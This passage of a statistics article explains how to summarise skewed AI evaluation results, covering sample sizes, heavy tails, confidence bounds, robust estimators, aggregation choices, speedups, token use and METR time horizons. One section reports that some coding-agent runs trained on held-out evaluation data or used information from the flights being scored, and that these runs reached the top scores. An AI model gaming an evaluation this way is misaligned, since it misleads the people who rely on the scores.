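$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\bar Y)}{E[Y]} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n\,E[Y]^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}}.$$

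For this to be 10%, $n$ has to be $100(e^4 - 1)$, or about 5,400 runs.

For a quantile, start with the share of runs at or below the true value $q_\alpha$. That share varies around $\alpha$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. Dividing by the density $f$ of the outcomes at that point turns an error in the share into an error in the quantile:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat q_\alpha) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}.$$

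At the median, the log-normal density is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) = 0.199$, so the relative standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2n}$. It reaches 10% at about 630 runs. The same kind of large-sample calculation gives the other rows:

| Summary | True value | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1 | 400 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.31 | 510 |
| Median | 1 | 630 |
| 95th percentile | 26.8 | 1,800 |
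| Mean | 7.39 | 5,400 |
| 99th percentile | 105 | 5,600 |
| Expected shortfall, worst tenth | 56.4 | 8,900 |
| 99.9th percentile | 483 | 35,000 |

The mean needs more than eight times as many runs as the median. But the 99th percentile needs slightly more runs than the mean because few outcomes fall near it.

How many more runs it takes to estimate the mean than the median depends heavily on the skew. With $\sigma = 1$, the mean takes about 170 runs and the median about 160. With $\sigma = 3$, the mean takes about 810,000 and the median about 1,400.

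If the evaluator knows that the outcomes are log-normal, they can estimate the mean as $\exp(\hat\mu + \hat\sigma^2/2)$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the average and variance of the logarithms of the outcomes. This needs about 1,200 runs instead of 5,400 because it uses ordinary runs to predict the tail. If the real tail has a different shape, the estimate converges to the wrong number as runs are added.

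### Why a small sample usually understates the mean

The sample mean is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true mean over many repetitions of a test, but a single small test of a right-skewed outcome usually underestimates it. In the log-normal example, half of the mean comes from outcomes above 54.6, which make up only 2.3% of runs. A test with 30 runs has a 50% chance of containing none of these outcomes, and the sample mean in tests without any averages 3.8. Occasional tests with a very large outcome overestimate the mean by enough to balance the many that underestimate it.

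The pattern is stronger for model A. In 60% of ten-run tests, its sample mean is 1, and in the rest it is at least 10.9, so it is never close to the true mean of 5.95. An evaluator comparing that sample mean with model B's constant 3 would rank the two models in the wrong order 60% of the time.

The usual error bar doesn't show that a sample is missing large outcomes, because such a sample also has a small standard deviation. The estimate is then too low and the interval around it too narrow. When all ten of model A's runs give 1, the estimated standard error is zero.

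### When the variance is infinite

A Pareto distribution with a tail parameter between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The sample mean still converges to the true mean, but its standard error is infinite for every sample size, and its typical error shrinks more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. With a tail parameter of 1.5, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many runs. With a tail parameter of 1.1, it shrinks like $n^{-1/11}$, and the same reduction takes 100 billion times as many runs.

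No estimator of the mean can avoid this slow rate in general. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, consider distributions for which $E|Y-\mu|^{1+a}$ is finite for some $a$ between 0 and 1. For every estimator, some distribution of this kind gives errors of order $n^{-a/(1+a)}$, which is again $n^{-1/3}$ when $a = 0.5$.

The underestimation is also worse. With a tail parameter of 1.1, one run in 1,000 exceeds 534, and outcomes below that level contribute only 5.1 of the mean of 11. Outcomes below the level that one run in a million exceeds still contribute only 7.9. The median of the same distribution is easy to estimate, and its relative standard error falls to 10% after about 83 runs.

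Software will print a standard error for the mean even when the underlying distribution has infinite variance, because any finite sample has a finite variance. A simple check is how much of the total comes from the largest run. A large share suggests that the error bar is unreliable, but a small share is only weak evidence that it is reliable, since the sample may have missed the tail.

### Confidence intervals for a mean need a bound

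Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that this problem has no general solution. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states that if a one-sided test of the mean is valid at the 5% level for every distribution with a finite mean, it never has more than a 5% chance of detecting anything. An evaluator could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, as a consequence, no method can guarantee coverage for all unbounded outcomes and still return finite intervals.

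*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 100 runs all give 0, and a method reports a 95% interval for the mean with an upper limit of 10. If a model's outcome is 1,592 with probability 0.69% and 0 otherwise, its mean is 11, but half of all 100-run tests contain only zeros. The method's interval misses the mean in all of those tests, so its coverage is at most 50%. Any other finite upper limit fails in the same way, because the rare outcome can always be made larger.

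Knowing that outcomes can't be negative solves half of the problem. Zhu and Duchi show that it allows a valid lower limit for the mean. To test whether the mean is at most $\theta$, they compute

$$T(\theta) = \min_{0 \le t \le 1}\ \prod_{i=1}^n \left(1 - t + t\,\frac{y_i}{\theta}\right)^{-1}$$

and reject if $T(\theta)$ is at most 0.05. The product before inversion is the final wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes a share $t$ of it on each run, with a payoff of $y_i/\theta$ per unit staked. If the mean is at most $\theta$, the bets are not favourable, so a twentyfold gain is unlikely. The difficult part of the proof is that the test remains valid even though the evaluator picks the best $t$ after seeing the data.

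If 100 runs of model A contain exactly five bad ones, the resulting 95% lower limit on the mean is about 2.3. There is still no upper limit because, as *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) explains, an unseen event with probability $\tau$ and value $v/\tau$ adds $v$ to the mean, and no amount of sampling can rule out such an event. For harm or cost, evaluators usually need the upper limit.

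A known ceiling makes an upper limit possible. If outcomes lie in a range of width $B$, Hoeffding's interval

$$\bar y \pm B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

contains the mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that it can be quite conservative, because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits. The empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample variance instead, plus a correction for the chance that the sample variance is too small. For model A on a scale from 1 to 100, the 95% intervals extend this far on either side of the sample mean, if the sample variance equals the true one:

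| Runs | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The usual normal interval, two standard errors either side of the sample mean, is much narrower, but it has no guarantee in small samples, as the tests with ten identical runs show. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) studies another interval that is valid at every sample size. This interval always contains the sample mean, and it allows independent outcomes to have different distributions as long as they share a mean. As the sample grows, its width approaches that of the normal interval.

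Knowing the maximum possible value does little to help bound the mean when that maximum is far above most results. Suppose a token budget allows a million tokens per run, and 300 runs use almost none. Any valid 95% upper limit for the mean must still be at least about 9,900 tokens, because a model that used the whole budget in 1% of runs and almost nothing in the rest would average about 10,000 tokens, yet would produce 300 such low-use runs nearly 5% of the time. Lowering the actual budget to 100,000 tokens would cut the 9,900 figure tenfold without more runs.

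### Robust estimators that still target the mean

Median-of-means is the simplest alternative to the sample mean. The evaluator splits the $n$ runs at random into $k$ equal groups, averages each group and reports the median of the averages. With $m = n/k$ runs per group, Chebyshev's inequality gives each average at least a 75% chance of being within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of the true mean, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the outcome. The median can be further away only if at least half of the groups miss. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the chance of this is at most $e^{-k/8}$, so choosing $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$, rounded up, keeps the error below

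$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the sample mean, if nothing is known beyond a finite variance, the corresponding bound is $\sigma\sqrt{1/(n\delta)}$.

Median-of-means has a tighter bound than the sample mean at high confidence. At 99.9%, its bound is 14.9 $\sigma/\sqrt n$, compared with 31.6 $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the sample mean. At 95%, the sample mean has the tighter bound, 4.5 $\sigma/\sqrt n$ compared with 9.8 $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so an evaluator who wants a 95% interval gains nothing from the median-of-means guarantee.

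In small samples, median-of-means can also behave more like a median than a mean. Suppose an evaluator splits 110 runs of model A into 11 groups of ten. Each group has a 60% chance of containing no bad run and averaging 1, so the median of the 11 averages is 1 about 75% of the time, although the true mean is 5.95. The guarantee still holds because it allows an error of 13.6 for groups of ten. The estimate converges to the mean as the groups grow, but they need to be large enough that most contain some bad runs.

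Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large outcomes gradually. The sample mean is the number $y$ for which the deviations $y_i - y$ add up to zero. Catoni instead solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(a(y_i - y)\big) = 0,$$

where $\psi(x) = \log(1 + x + x^2/2)$ for positive $x$, and $\psi(-x) = -\psi(x)$. Small deviations count almost in full, and large ones count roughly as their logarithm. The factor $a$ shrinks as the sample grows, so that eventually nearly all deviations count in full and the target remains the mean. On 100 runs of model A with exactly five bad ones, tuned for 95% confidence, the estimate is about 5.5.

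Catoni's guarantee has the best possible constant, and at 95% confidence its bound is about 2.7 in the same units, better than the sample mean's 4.5. However, choosing $a$ requires the variance or an upper bound on it, and Lugosi and Mendelson say that assuming a known variance is generally unrealistic. Both estimators also depend on the confidence level. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no single estimator can have this kind of guarantee at widely different confidence levels if the only assumption is that the variance is finite.

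Trimming can also target the mean if the trimmed share shrinks as the sample grows. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that uses half of the runs to set a lower and an upper cut-off, moves any outcome in the other half that falls beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and then averages that second half. For 95% confidence, the cut-offs affect about 2.7% of the runs at each end with 1,000 runs in each half, and about 0.027% with 100,000.

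The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs regardless of sample size. It is precise because it estimates a different quantity from the mean. In the log-normal example, it converges to 1.31 as runs are added, while the mean is 7.39.

### Confidence intervals for quantiles

For a quantile, an evaluator can compute a valid confidence interval without any bound on the outcomes. Sort the $n$ outcomes from lowest to highest. If the distribution is continuous, the number of outcomes at or below the true $\alpha$-quantile has a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability $\alpha$. The interval from the $j$-th to the $k$-th outcome therefore contains the quantile with probability

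$$\sum_{i=j}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

With ties, as on a coarse harm scale, the coverage is at least this high.

With 20 runs sorted from lowest to highest, the interval from the 6th to the 15th outcome contains the true median 95.9% of the time. With 1,000 sorted runs, the interval from the 937th to the 964th outcome contains the true 95th percentile about 95% of the time. In the log-normal example, those two outcomes are typically around 21 and 36, and the true 95th percentile is 26.8.

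For a high quantile and few runs, even the largest outcome may be too low to serve as an upper limit. All $n$ outcomes fall below the $\alpha$-quantile with probability $\alpha^n$, so the largest one reaches it with 95% confidence only if $\alpha^n \le 0.05$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \alpha}.$$

| Quantile | Smallest number of independent runs |
|---|---|
| Median | 5 |
| 90th percentile | 29 |
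| 95th percentile | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 299 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,995 |
| 99.99th percentile | 29,956 |

An evaluator who runs each prompt once therefore needs about 3,000 prompts to be 95% confident that the largest outcome seen exceeds the 99.9th percentile. By the same calculation, an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Both statements assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest, and running 30 prompts 100 times each doesn't meet that condition. With 3,000 prompts, any conclusion about outcomes rarer than 1 in 1,000 requires extrapolation.

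The upper limit is also loose. In the log-normal example, the largest of 3,000 outcomes has a median of about 1,100, more than twice the true 99.9th percentile of 483. An evaluator who reports the maximum as an estimate of that percentile will usually overstate it. The evaluator would need 35,000 runs to estimate the percentile within 10% (see the earlier table).

### The Atari study and the case for the interquartile mean

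Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, faced these problems before those evaluating language models did. Training runs were expensive, so many papers reported the median over tasks from only three to five runs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this practice on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives each system two to three hours of play. They ran five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

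The reported medians varied so much that the published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may have been wrong. The medians were also biased. The usual procedure averages each game's runs and takes the median of those averages, and noise in the averages can change which game is in the middle. Suppose one game always scores 0.4, another always scores 0.5, and a third scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 1, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.45.

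In the Atari data, the size and direction of this bias differed between algorithms. For the algorithm SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly thought were enough. They also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement by the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a 20% difference.

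The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median and detected the same improvements with far fewer runs. It uses the values of half of all scores, while the median depends on the values of only one or two. The advantage is smaller in the log-normal example, at 510 runs against 630. The Atari comparison also changes how scores are combined, since the interquartile mean pools all runs of all games while the median first averages within each game. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the runs of each game, were reliable from about ten runs but too narrow with three.

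### Rankings that depend on the interquartile mean

The interquartile mean is now common in reinforcement learning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses it instead of reporting only means or medians, and warns that which algorithm appears best depends substantially on the metric. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write fast code for processors, defines the interquartile mean and the median but reports the geometric mean in its main tables because its outcomes are speedup ratios.

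The choice of summary can determine how large an improvement appears. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compares an Atari algorithm called BBF with a new version that combines five copies of it. The interquartile mean rises by 14%, from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is average human performance. The plain mean, calculated from the per-game results, rises by less than 2%, from 1.97 to 2.00. Most of the discrepancy comes from one game, Breakout, where the score falls from 11.7 to 6.4. Nearly all Breakout runs are in the top quarter for both algorithms, which the interquartile mean excludes, so this loss hardly affects it. Leaving the loss out is reasonable if the goal is to measure performance on a typical game, and the new version scores higher on 15 of the 26 games.

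Low scores can disappear in the same way. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for exploring unfamiliar environments, including variants of its own. One variant ranks second by the interquartile mean of the share of each environment explored, but fifth by the median. Yang and colleagues explain that some of that variant's runs collapse in the two hardest mazes, and that the interquartile mean trims those runs.

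Their table of averages shows that the median reflected the collapse partly by luck. In one maze, the failed runs pulled the variant's average down to 0.774, below the middle of its 13 environment averages, which left its median at 0.825. If it had matched the full method there, its median would have been 0.869, enough for second place. In the other maze, its average of 0.091 was its lowest, but any value below the median would have had the same effect on the median.

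Yang and colleagues see this trimming as a reason to use the interquartile mean, because they want to report typical performance. *SACHI* (2026) also recommends it as robust to "both lucky outliers and catastrophic seeds" (a seed is one training run with its own random starting point). For a safety evaluation, the catastrophic runs may be the main result. The interquartile mean would stay the same even if every run in the top quarter were as harmful as the scale allows. Model A's interquartile mean is 1, the same as if it had no bad runs.

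This objection concerns the functional itself, so a better estimate of the interquartile mean would not resolve it. It is also separate from the finding that the interquartile mean is not elicitable on its own, which matters for forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues themselves recommend reporting other measures alongside the interquartile mean, including the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. Every run below the target counts towards that gap. A safety evaluator could similarly report the average harm above an acceptable level.

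### Repeated runs of coding agents

Identical runs can vary too much for a reliable ranking even without a heavy tail. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a working program that predicts flight delays. The researchers scored each improved program on a million flights the agents had not seen, measuring the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents with two models each, repeating every pairing 52 times under fixed settings.

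Among runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing of agent and model was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that each side needs $16\,s^2/d^2$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the difference to detect. This gives about 20 runs for the 0.0095 gap and about 66 for the 0.0053 gap, the widest between two agents on one model. These run counts are probably too low, because they picked the gaps after seeing the data.

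The cause was the agents' similar quality rather than skew, since the mean and median of every pairing were within 0.003 of each other. The paper also cites Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran agents ten times on 500 programming tasks and found the same problem for success rates. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points took about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and 1 point took about 36.

The rule-breaking runs formed a tail at the top of the scale. Ten of the 312 runs either trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Counting them moves the pairing of the agent Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash from fifth to third of six by mean score. An interquartile mean would limit their effect on the ranking, but it would also hide that five of that pairing's 52 runs broke the rules.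 Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka remove such runs before comparing quality and report the rate of rule-breaking separately.

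## How benchmarks combine skewed results over runs, prompts and tasks

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task many times. Most benchmarks contain many tasks or prompts with a few runs of each, and evaluators combine the outcomes one level at a time. They can use a different summary at each level, and when outcomes are skewed, the order of those summaries affects the result.

### The order of aggregation

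Suppose an evaluator runs three prompts three times each and gets the harm ratings (0, 0, 9), (0, 0, 9) and (0, 9, 9). The prompt means are 3, 3 and 6, and their mean is 4, the same as the mean of all nine ratings. The median of the prompt means is 3, but the median of all nine ratings is 0.

With $M$ prompts and $N$ runs of each, the order makes no difference to the mean because a double sum comes out the same either way:

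$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j} y_{ij}.$$

No such rule holds for medians. The same five 0s and four 9s could also have fallen as (0, 9, 9), (0, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0):

| Summary | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of prompt means | 4 | 4 |
| Median of all nine ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Median of prompt means | 3 | 6 |
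| Mean of prompt medians | 3 | 6 |
| Median of prompt medians | 0 | 9 |

In the second arrangement, the median of medians is 9 even though most ratings are 0, in the same way that a party can win two of three districts with four of nine votes.

The median of all ratings describes a typical run, while the median of prompt means describes the average result on a typical prompt. For pass/fail outcomes, averaging each prompt's runs first is more informative, because the median of all ratings can only be 0 or 1. However, the Atari study showed that noise in the prompt means biases their median.

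Some evaluators take the best run instead of the average. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents four times on every task. Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. On VitaBench, a set of 400 simulated service tasks, the model MiniMax M3 with the Codex CLI harness solved 77.5% of tasks at least once, the highest share among the four harnesses tested with that model. Its average success rate was 45.1%, the lowest of the four. With the DeepAgents harness, the figures were 77.25% and 51.0%. For a user who can recognise a correct result and retry, the two harnesses are practically tied, with a difference of one task in 400. For someone who will run each task once, DeepAgents is clearly ahead.

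### Unequal numbers of runs and questions

Even for means, the order in which results are combined matters when groups differ in size. If one prompt fails on none of its 90 runs and another fails on all of its 10, the pooled failure rate is 10%, but the mean of the two prompts' rates is 50%. *KernelGenBench* tests operators, which are mathematical operations such as a matrix product. It combines each operator's test cases before it combines operators, so that an operator with many test cases counts no more than one with few.

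METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families of similar tasks equally. Its roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, and each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if each task had a weight of 1, or 1 if each family did.

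Benchmark questions can also form families that nobody has labelled. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, grouped the questions of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them. They then measured how evenly performance is spread over the groups. Let $w_i$ be the share of questions in group $i$, $a_i$ the model's accuracy there, $\mu$ its overall accuracy and $b$ a scale factor. Each group gets a mass

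$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

with the masses adding up to 1. The measure, HARMONY, is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ divided by its largest possible value, $\log k$ for $k$ groups. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed overly similar questions, accuracy on the medical benchmark PubMedQA shifted substantially, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable.

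The shifts are good evidence that the mix of questions can affect an average, but HARMONY does not reliably show whether it does. If a model has the same accuracy in two groups that hold 90% and 10% of the questions, reweighting the groups would not change the average, yet HARMONY is only 0.47. If two groups of equal size have accuracies of 0% and 100%, HARMONY is 1, its best value, although the average of 50% describes neither group. The pruning comparison is also biased in HARMONY's favour, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Reporting each group's size and accuracy would avoid these problems.

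### Changes of units

Because the median depends only on the order of the outcomes, the median of $g(Y)$ is $g$ applied to the median of $Y$ for any increasing function $g$, such as the logarithm. The mean has this property only when $g$ is a straight line, as in converting seconds to minutes.

Suppose agent A needs 1, 1 and 10 hours for three tasks and agent B needs 3 hours for each. An evaluator could report hours per task or tasks per hour:

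| Summary | A, hours per task | B, hours per task | A, tasks per hour | B, tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Median | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | 2.15 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The arithmetic mean ranks B as faster in hours per task but A as faster in tasks per hour. The median and the geometric mean rank A as faster in both units.

The rule for medians has a small exception when the number of outcomes is even. Software then usually reports the midpoint of the middle two, and transforming the outcomes may not transform that midpoint in the same way. If the middle two outcomes are 1 and 9, the median is 5. Their square roots are 1 and 3, with a median of 2, which corresponds to 4 on the original scale.

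A larger problem is that when each task has its own units, changing one task's units can reverse the order of two models' medians. Suppose two models have outcomes of (2, 4, 9) and (3, 3, 9) on three tasks, with medians of 4 and 3. Dividing the second task's outcomes by 10 changes the medians to 2 and 3. The geometric mean avoids this problem, because multiplying one task's outcomes by a constant multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor.

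Another option is the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. It uses only the order of models within each task. The table shows whether changing units can alter the ranking of models under each summary, assuming the median is always one of the observed outcomes.

| Summary over tasks | Same increasing change on every task | Different positive factor for each task | Different increasing change for each task |
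|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median | No | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean win rate | No | No | No |

### Geometric means of speedups

Speedups are ratios of running times, and their arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. If a new program is twice as fast as the old one on one task and half as fast on another, its speedups are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. The old program's speedups relative to the new one are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each program appears to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$ whichever program is the baseline.

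*KernelGenBench*, which reports geometric means, uses the same pair of numbers to argue against the arithmetic mean. On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving are equal steps in opposite directions. The geometric mean averages those steps, so it minimizes squared error on logarithms.

The geometric mean gives every task the same weight, whether it takes a second or an hour. For someone who will run the whole set of tasks, the total time is what counts. Suppose the two tasks took the old program 100 seconds and 1 second. If the new program is twice as fast on the long task and half as fast on the short one, the total falls from 101 seconds to 52. If it is the other way round, the total rises to 200.5 seconds. The geometric mean speedup is 1 in both cases. The total is the arithmetic mean of the times multiplied by the number of tasks, so the arithmetic mean of times is the right basis here.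 In terms of speedups $s_i$, with $B_i$ the old time on task $i$ and $T_i = B_i/s_i$ the new one, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{\sum_i B_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \left(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}\right)^{-1}, \qquad w_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_k B_k},$$

a harmonic mean weighted by the old times. For a benchmark of separate operators there is often no fixed workload to supply those weights, which is a good reason for using the geometric mean.

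*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI agents speed up 722 small programs, called kernels. For each input, it times the original and the agent's version repeatedly and takes the ratio of their median running times as the speedup. Using medians keeps an occasional slow timing from distorting the ratio. If a statistical test finds no clear difference between the two sets of times, the speedup counts as 1. The benchmark then takes the geometric mean of the speedups over each kernel's inputs, and then the geometric mean of those results over all solved kernels.

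Speedups vary much more across an agent's repeated attempts than across repeated timings. Budanaz and colleagues ran one model 20 times on a kernel called kmp with identical settings, and its speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. Changing one run in 20 from a speedup of 1 to 100 adds 4.95 to the arithmetic mean but multiplies the geometric mean by only 1.26. The geometric mean is less sensitive to such a run but still noisy. Budanaz and colleagues estimate that with one attempt at each of 40 kernels, they could reliably detect only speed differences of at least a factor of 1.3 to 2, depending on the kernel and model.

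Agents also fail to produce a correct program for some tasks, which leaves no speedup to average. In *KernelGenBench*'s results on 210 operators, the agent AutoKernel with the model Qwen3.5-27b has the highest geometric mean speedup, 1.02, but solved only 47% of the operators. The agent AKO4all with Claude Opus 4.6 has a geometric mean of 0.97 and solved 83%. AKO4all beat the reference program on 47% of all 210 operators, compared with 28% for AutoKernel. *KernelGenBench* warns against ranking methods by speedups on different sets of solved operators. When Budanaz and colleagues test a change to an agent, they avoid this problem by comparing speeds only on kernels that the agent solved both with and without the change. They report the success rate separately because this comparison leaves out kernels solved in only one of the two cases.

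Failed attempts also use tokens, so Budanaz and colleagues include all kernels when they compare token costs. They again use the geometric mean of ratios, which can move in the opposite direction from total token use. Suppose a change to the agent halves token use on nine kernels that took 1 million tokens each and doubles it on one that took 100 million. By the geometric mean, token use has fallen by a factor of 1.74, but the total has risen from 109 million tokens to 204.5 million.

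### Token use in agent benchmarks

Token use is skewed enough for the difference between mean and median to matter. Zhang and colleagues analysed 52,168 runs and found that mean token use exceeded the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In the three most skewed combinations, the mean was roughly seven to twelve times the median.

The most extreme concentration of token use reported is for the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the Pi CLI harness on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 programming tasks that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. The 5% of runs with the highest token use consumed about 83% of all tokens, and failed attempts accounted for almost all of the total. With four runs per task, that 5% is nine of 180 runs, which used on average about 93 times as many tokens per run as the other 171.

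Zhang and colleagues report the mean over all attempts, including failures, which is the number needed for budgeting. This mean is imprecise, however, because it depends on how many very long runs occur. The expected number is nine, and if the runs were independent, chance variation in that number alone would give the mean a relative standard error of about 28%. The median would be more stable but would miss nearly all of the cost.

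An agent can use few tokens by giving up early, so low token use is not necessarily a sign of efficiency. On ClawMark, a set of simulated office tasks that last several days, the model Kimi K2.7 used few tokens with the harnesses Codex CLI and Pi CLI, but scored only about 12 out of 100 with each. It scored 70 with a third harness, OpenCode. One remedy is to divide total token use, including failures, by the number of successes. Zhang and colleagues also report this ratio.

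To compare harnesses across several benchmarks, they put each harness's mean token use on a common scale within each pairing of a model and a benchmark, then take the geometric mean over the 18 pairings. Token use differs so much between benchmarks that an arithmetic mean of raw token counts would mostly reflect the benchmark with the highest use. One agent system used over a hundred times as many tokens on one benchmark as on another.

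The ranking still depends on the summary. Codex CLI has the lowest geometric mean of relative token use, at 0.877, compared with 0.906 for Pi CLI and 1.095 for DeepAgents. But Pi CLI used fewer tokens than its opponent in the largest share of head-to-head comparisons, 55.6%, compared with 51.9% for DeepAgents and 48.2% for Codex CLI. Codex CLI wins fewer comparisons than DeepAgents but tends to win them by larger factors. The confidence intervals for Codex CLI and Pi CLI overlap on both measures, so it is unclear which of the two uses fewer tokens.

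When the numbers to be combined are close together, the choice hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues also rate how much of the best score available to each model a harness achieves, and combine three models' ratings by geometric mean. For Codex CLI the ratings are 72.4, 60.5 and 91.2. Their arithmetic mean is 74.7 and their geometric mean 73.6, and none of the four harnesses changes rank. A useful approximation is

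$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}} \approx e^{s^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. It is exact for a log-normal distribution. In this case $s$ is 0.17 and the formula gives a difference of 1.4%, as observed.

### Human completion times in METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current method, Time Horizon 1.1, still estimates this length with the geometric mean of successful human completion times. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

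One of the main authors of the original time horizon paper wrote for METR in January 2026 that arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%. This fits a later METR analysis, which models each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by log-normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log scale. About 80% of individual times are then within a factor of three of the true length. For a task with $n$ human times, the expected arithmetic mean exceeds the expected geometric mean by a factor of

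$$\exp\left(\frac{0.78^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right),$$

which is 1.22 for three times and 1.26 for four.

The effect on the time horizon follows from METR's formula. It models the probability that an agent succeeds on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls with length. If every task length were 25% higher, a 25% higher $h$ would fit the data exactly as well. All models' horizons would rise by the same factor, so the time in which horizons double would not change. In practice the increase would be uneven, because a task with a single human time has the same arithmetic and geometric mean.

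The geometric mean is a sensible estimate of how long a typical skilled person takes, and it is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to one very slow participant. An evaluator would want the arithmetic mean to estimate how many hours of paid work an agent could replace over many tasks, since an employer also pays for the slow attempts.

METR excluded failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This makes the measured task lengths shorter than they would be if, for example, a failure after five hours were treated as evidence that the task takes more than five hours.

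25% is modest compared with the other uncertainties. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Noise in the task lengths may also inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. One correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

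### Quantiles over prompt wordings

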